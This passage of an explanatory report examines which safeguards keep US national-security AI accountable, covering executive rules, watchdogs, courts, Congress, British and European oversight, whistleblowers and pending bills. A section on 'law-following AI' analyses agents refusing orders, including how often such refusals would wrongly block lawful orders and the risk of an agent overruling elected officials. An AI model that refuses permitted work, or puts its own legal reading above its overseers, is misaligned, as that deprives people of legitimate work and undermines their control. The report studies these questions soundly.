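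People also value democracy for different reasons. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in it because he does not know what the right values are and wants a society that can find and correct its mistakes. By that standard, an American victory would be a failure if nobody could correct the winners afterward, even if the winners meant well. Someone who mainly wants the United States to be more powerful than China could still call it a success.

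## Which safeguards can keep national-security AI accountable?

Most American rules written for national-security AI come from the executive branch, so a president can withdraw them, as Trump did in June 2026. Acts of Congress and court orders are harder to escape, but they help only if somebody outside the agencies learns what the AI is doing.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who worked on national security law in the Biden White House, calls this difficulty the "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. Classification already keeps most outsiders from seeing how agencies make decisions, and with AI, even the officials who use a model often cannot tell how it reached its answer. Suppose a model picks one man's phone out of millions and recommends watching him. He cannot complain because he does not know he is being watched. The analyst who approved the surveillance can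 show an investigator the model's output, but may be unable to say which of thousands of data points mattered, or whether one of them was the man's religion. Deeks worries that mistakes become harder to find, and that it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible for them, even when officials act in good faith.

### Rules the executive writes for itself

The most detailed rules were in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied Biden's memorandum. It protected human control of nuclear launches and barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies also had to assess and monitor a wider group of "high-impact" uses, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The word "solely"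 left room for evasion, since an agency could track a protester without breaking the rule if his foreign contacts were part of the reason.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum cancelled the framework, and EPIC objects that nothing comparable replaced it. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. Its ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing, because such surveillance was already illegal. A standard clause prevents anyone from enforcing the memorandum in court. Officials had until 3 September to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, but do not appear to have published one by early December.

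The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, has lasted longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces it to November 2012, and the Pentagon last reissued it in January 2023. The directive does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but it requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need. Outsiders cannot judge how well this works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not say whether it had reviewed any autonomous weapons.

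The directive also covers weapons better than the software that picks their targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should count as a weapon system. Otherwise an officer could approve a list of targets after a few seconds' thought, as Israeli analysts reportedly did with Lavender, without triggering the review the directive requires. Trump ordered the directive to be updated by the same September deadline and reviewed every year after that. Annual reviews could keep the rules current, but they also give each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen them.

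### Watchdogs the president can dismiss

Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can demand internal records and subpoena outsiders. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. An inspector general with technical staff could check an AI system in similar detail, for example by rerunning it on old cases. However, the defence secretary can stop his inspector general's investigations on national security grounds if he gives Congress his reasons.

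When Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government in January 2025, he did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, from both parties, who can read secret files on counterterrorism programmes. It can only give advice, but that has sometimes been enough to change policy. In January 2014 the board reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

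On 21 January 2025 the White House asked two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. According to The Record, the board could then no longer open or close projects, but its staff could continue work it had already approved.

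A judge ordered the two members reinstated in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the order in July, then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

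*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) took the members' side in November, while the board's case was still pending. The justices reasoned that the trade commission exercises executive power. The board gives no orders to anyone, so there is a respectable argument for treating it differently. But the law that created the board does not expressly protect its members from dismissal, so the president could win even without *Slaughter*.

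### Courts that need a plaintiff

A secret court of eleven federal judges has supervised foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the United States since 1978. It can reject agencies' requests or approve them with conditions. In 2009 one of its judges, Reggie Walton, found that the National Security Agency had broken the limits on searching phone records, and for some months he required it to seek approval for nearly every search. But the court usually hears only the government's side, and it learned of these violations because the government reported them. It also does not supervise agencies when they buy location data and use AI to search it.

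People who suspect that an agency is watching them can rarely sue in an ordinary court, because a plaintiff needs "standing", which means a concrete injury that a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners could not challenge Section 702 because they could not show that the government would certainly intercept their messages. Only the government knew whether it would, and it kept that secret. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because officials had announced their actions against it, but a person on a watch list produced by a classified model would have no evidence to show a judge.

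A leak can give people the evidence they need to challenge a secret programme in court. A few months after the *Clapper* decision, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a secret order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could prove an injury, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the phone-records programme was unlawful. The surveillance court had approved the programme for seven years before the leak, and the intelligence committees in Congress had known about it, but neither had stopped it.

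### Laws, money and the bills before Congress

The Church Committee's investigation of domestic spying produced institutions that have lasted half a century. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, the House followed in 1977, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a surveillance court. Later laws require the president to approve each covert action in writing and inform the committees. The attorney general's 1976 guidelines for FBI investigations proved weaker, because later attorneys general loosened them without needing approval from Congress.

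Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national-security AI modelled on the covert-action rules. Failing that, she suggests regular reports to Congress, or a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. These measures would give legislators information they now lack, but legislators cannot warn voters about what they learn from classified reports. Deeks concedes in Just Security that small staffs, limited expertise and party politics weaken congressional oversight.

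Congress can also refuse to pay for a programme. In 2003 it stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism, but journalists later reported that parts of the research had moved to the National Security Agency under other names. In 1984 Congress banned military aid to rebels in Nicaragua, but Ronald Reagan's officials kept supplying them, partly with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Appeals courts overturned the two best-known convictions that followed, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people.

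The next annual defence bill could turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the version a Senate committee finished in June. Operators would have to be able to intervene in or stop an autonomous weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses, and no AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Republicans accepted these provisions, which came largely from Democrats.

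The target records may matter most, because they would give an inspector or a court something to examine. But the text protects Americans from surveillance less specifically than other Democratic proposals, and the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test these weapons. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October. Congress was still negotiating the final text in early December.

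The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027. A unified command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that, without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three broader proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican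 backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

These bills mainly control companies, not the government's own use of AI. They would also give more power to the department that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop a president from firing the new regulator's head, so a president could use the approval process to punish a developer he disliked. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that danger.

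### Oversight in Britain and Europe

A British minister who authorises an interception needs a judicial commissioner's approval before it begins, or within three working days if the case is urgent. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads these commissioners and inspects the agencies. In 2019 the commissioner found that the security service MI5 had handled intercepted data unlawfully, and said he would examine its warrant applications more strictly until it fixed the problem. MI5 had known about the problem for some time before telling him. A prime minister normally cannot remove the commissioner mid-term unless both houses of Parliament agree, a much stronger protection than the American privacy board has. But the commissioner's powers concern how agencies obtain and keep data more than what their AI models infer from it.

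The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can question the agencies in secret, but the prime minister decides when it may publish. Boris Johnson held back its report on Russian interference until after the December 2019 election. People who suspect surveillance can challenge it more easily in the UK than in the United States, because a special tribunal hears secret evidence and does not require them to prove they were watched.

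European AI law mostly exempts national security uses. The exemption in the EU's AI Act covers private suppliers as well as agencies, though a company that sells the same system for ordinary policing must obey the act for that use. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, excludes national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

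Older law still applies to national-security AI systems that are exempt from newer laws. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception had lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval. A government cannot dismiss that court's judges, although it could ignore a judgment or withdraw from the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Companies, whistleblowers and reporters

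A company's use policy binds an agency only while the agency wants the product. After Anthropic was blacklisted, Trump's memorandum put other suppliers at risk too. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that eight companies have agreements to put AI on classified military networks, so the Pentagon can replace any company that refuses.

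Employees can report abuses that outsiders cannot see. An intelligence officer with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who passes it to Congress. A 2019 complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president followed that route. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it at first, but the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told Congress that it existed, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. The official route therefore depends on someone the president can remove, while an officer who takes classified information to a reporter risks prison.

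Reporters can publish what legislators may not discuss, but officials can go after their sources. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a Washington Post reporter during a leak investigation. Leaked documents are also limited evidence about AI. The one-page memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command revealed deadlines and intentions, but it could not show how often a classified model picks the wrong person.

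### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. They fear that an agent without this constraint would be an "AI henchman" that commits crimes for whoever controls it. They would start with high-stakes settings such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Nobody would have to translate the law into computer code, since current models can read and reason about statutes.

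An AI agent that refuses unlawful orders would work inside a secret agency, before the harm happens. But because almost all orders are lawful, most of its refusals could be mistakes. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. If it refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and only 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will block about 10 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. A commander would reasonably object, and the D.C. Circuit took a similar worry seriously when it ruled against Anthropic. The agent could instead pause and refer doubtful orders to a lawyer, but during an attack even a short pause may be too long.

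Official legal opinions are not always a safe guide for a national-security AI agent. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved interrogation methods that amounted to torture, and an agent trained to accept the department's opinions would have complied. But an agent that followed its own reading of the Constitution could overrule elected officials and their lawyers. Limiting its refusals to flagrant cases, such as orders to fire on a legislature or cancel an election, would avoid much of that risk.

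Trump's memorandum leaves some room for law-following AI agents, since it defines the chain of command as authority used "to accomplish a lawful objective". But an agency that controls a model can retrain it or buy a more obedient one, so Congress would have to require law-following agents by statute and have outsiders test them.

### Does oversight slow a country down?

Safeguards differ greatly in how much time they take. In his memorandum Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's use of AI while rivals pressed ahead, and a weapon that needs months of approval may indeed arrive too late. But recording why a system chose a target takes almost no time in battle, and an inspector can read the record afterwards. Rules that require advance approval can include an exception for emergencies. American surveillance law, for example, already lets the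 attorney general authorise urgent wiretaps and seek a judge's approval within seven days.

Rushing military automation can also cause losses. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automated identification, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how its rushed rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) also warned that accidents could lead allies to restrict American use of their bases and airspace, which would weaken the United States against any rival.

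Oversight can expose useless programmes as well as dangerous ones, as it did with the phone records. Deeks argues in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* that secrecy can make a policy worse by reducing the number of people who work on it. These examples support keeping records and auditing them everywhere, while reserving slow approvals for new weapons and for uses of AI against a country's own people. They do not show that oversight's benefits outweigh its drawbacks overall, because much of the evidence on both sides is classified.

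### What survives a hostile executive?

A hostile executive here means a president, or prime minister, who wants to use AI unlawfully and will dismiss or punish officials who object.

| Safeguard | What it can compel | How a hostile executive gets round it | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential frameworks and Pentagon directives | Obedience from officials | Rewrites or cancels them | No |
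| Inspectors general | Access to records | Dismisses them | Barely |
| US privacy board | Access to counterterrorism files | Removes enough members to stop its work | Not unless the members win in court |
| Surveillance court | Changes to surveillance, or an end to it | Misleads it, or uses data outside its control | Partly |
| Ordinary courts | Binding orders | Keeps victims from finding out | Yes, for harms people know about |
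| Congress | Laws, spending limits and testimony | Withholds information, diverts money or pardons offenders | Yes, if a majority wants to use its powers |
| Britain's commissioner | Refusal of warrants | Needs both houses of Parliament for removal | Mostly |
| Company use policies | Little beyond the contract | Switches supplier and punishes the company | Rarely |
| Whistleblowers and the press | Nothing directly | Prosecutes sources | Partly, because it is hard to silence everyone |
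| Law-following AI | Refusal by the agent itself | Retrains or replaces it | Only if outsiders control the testing |

The ordinary courts and Congress have the most durable powers but often lack information. Whistleblowers and reporters can supply it, at great personal risk. Congress could make the supply more reliable by assigning the job to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The president cannot dismiss the head of the GAO, who serves a 15-year term. *Slaughter* does not change that, because the GAO belongs to the legislature. The GAO would need technical experts and, because intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits, a clear legal right to examine classified AI systems.
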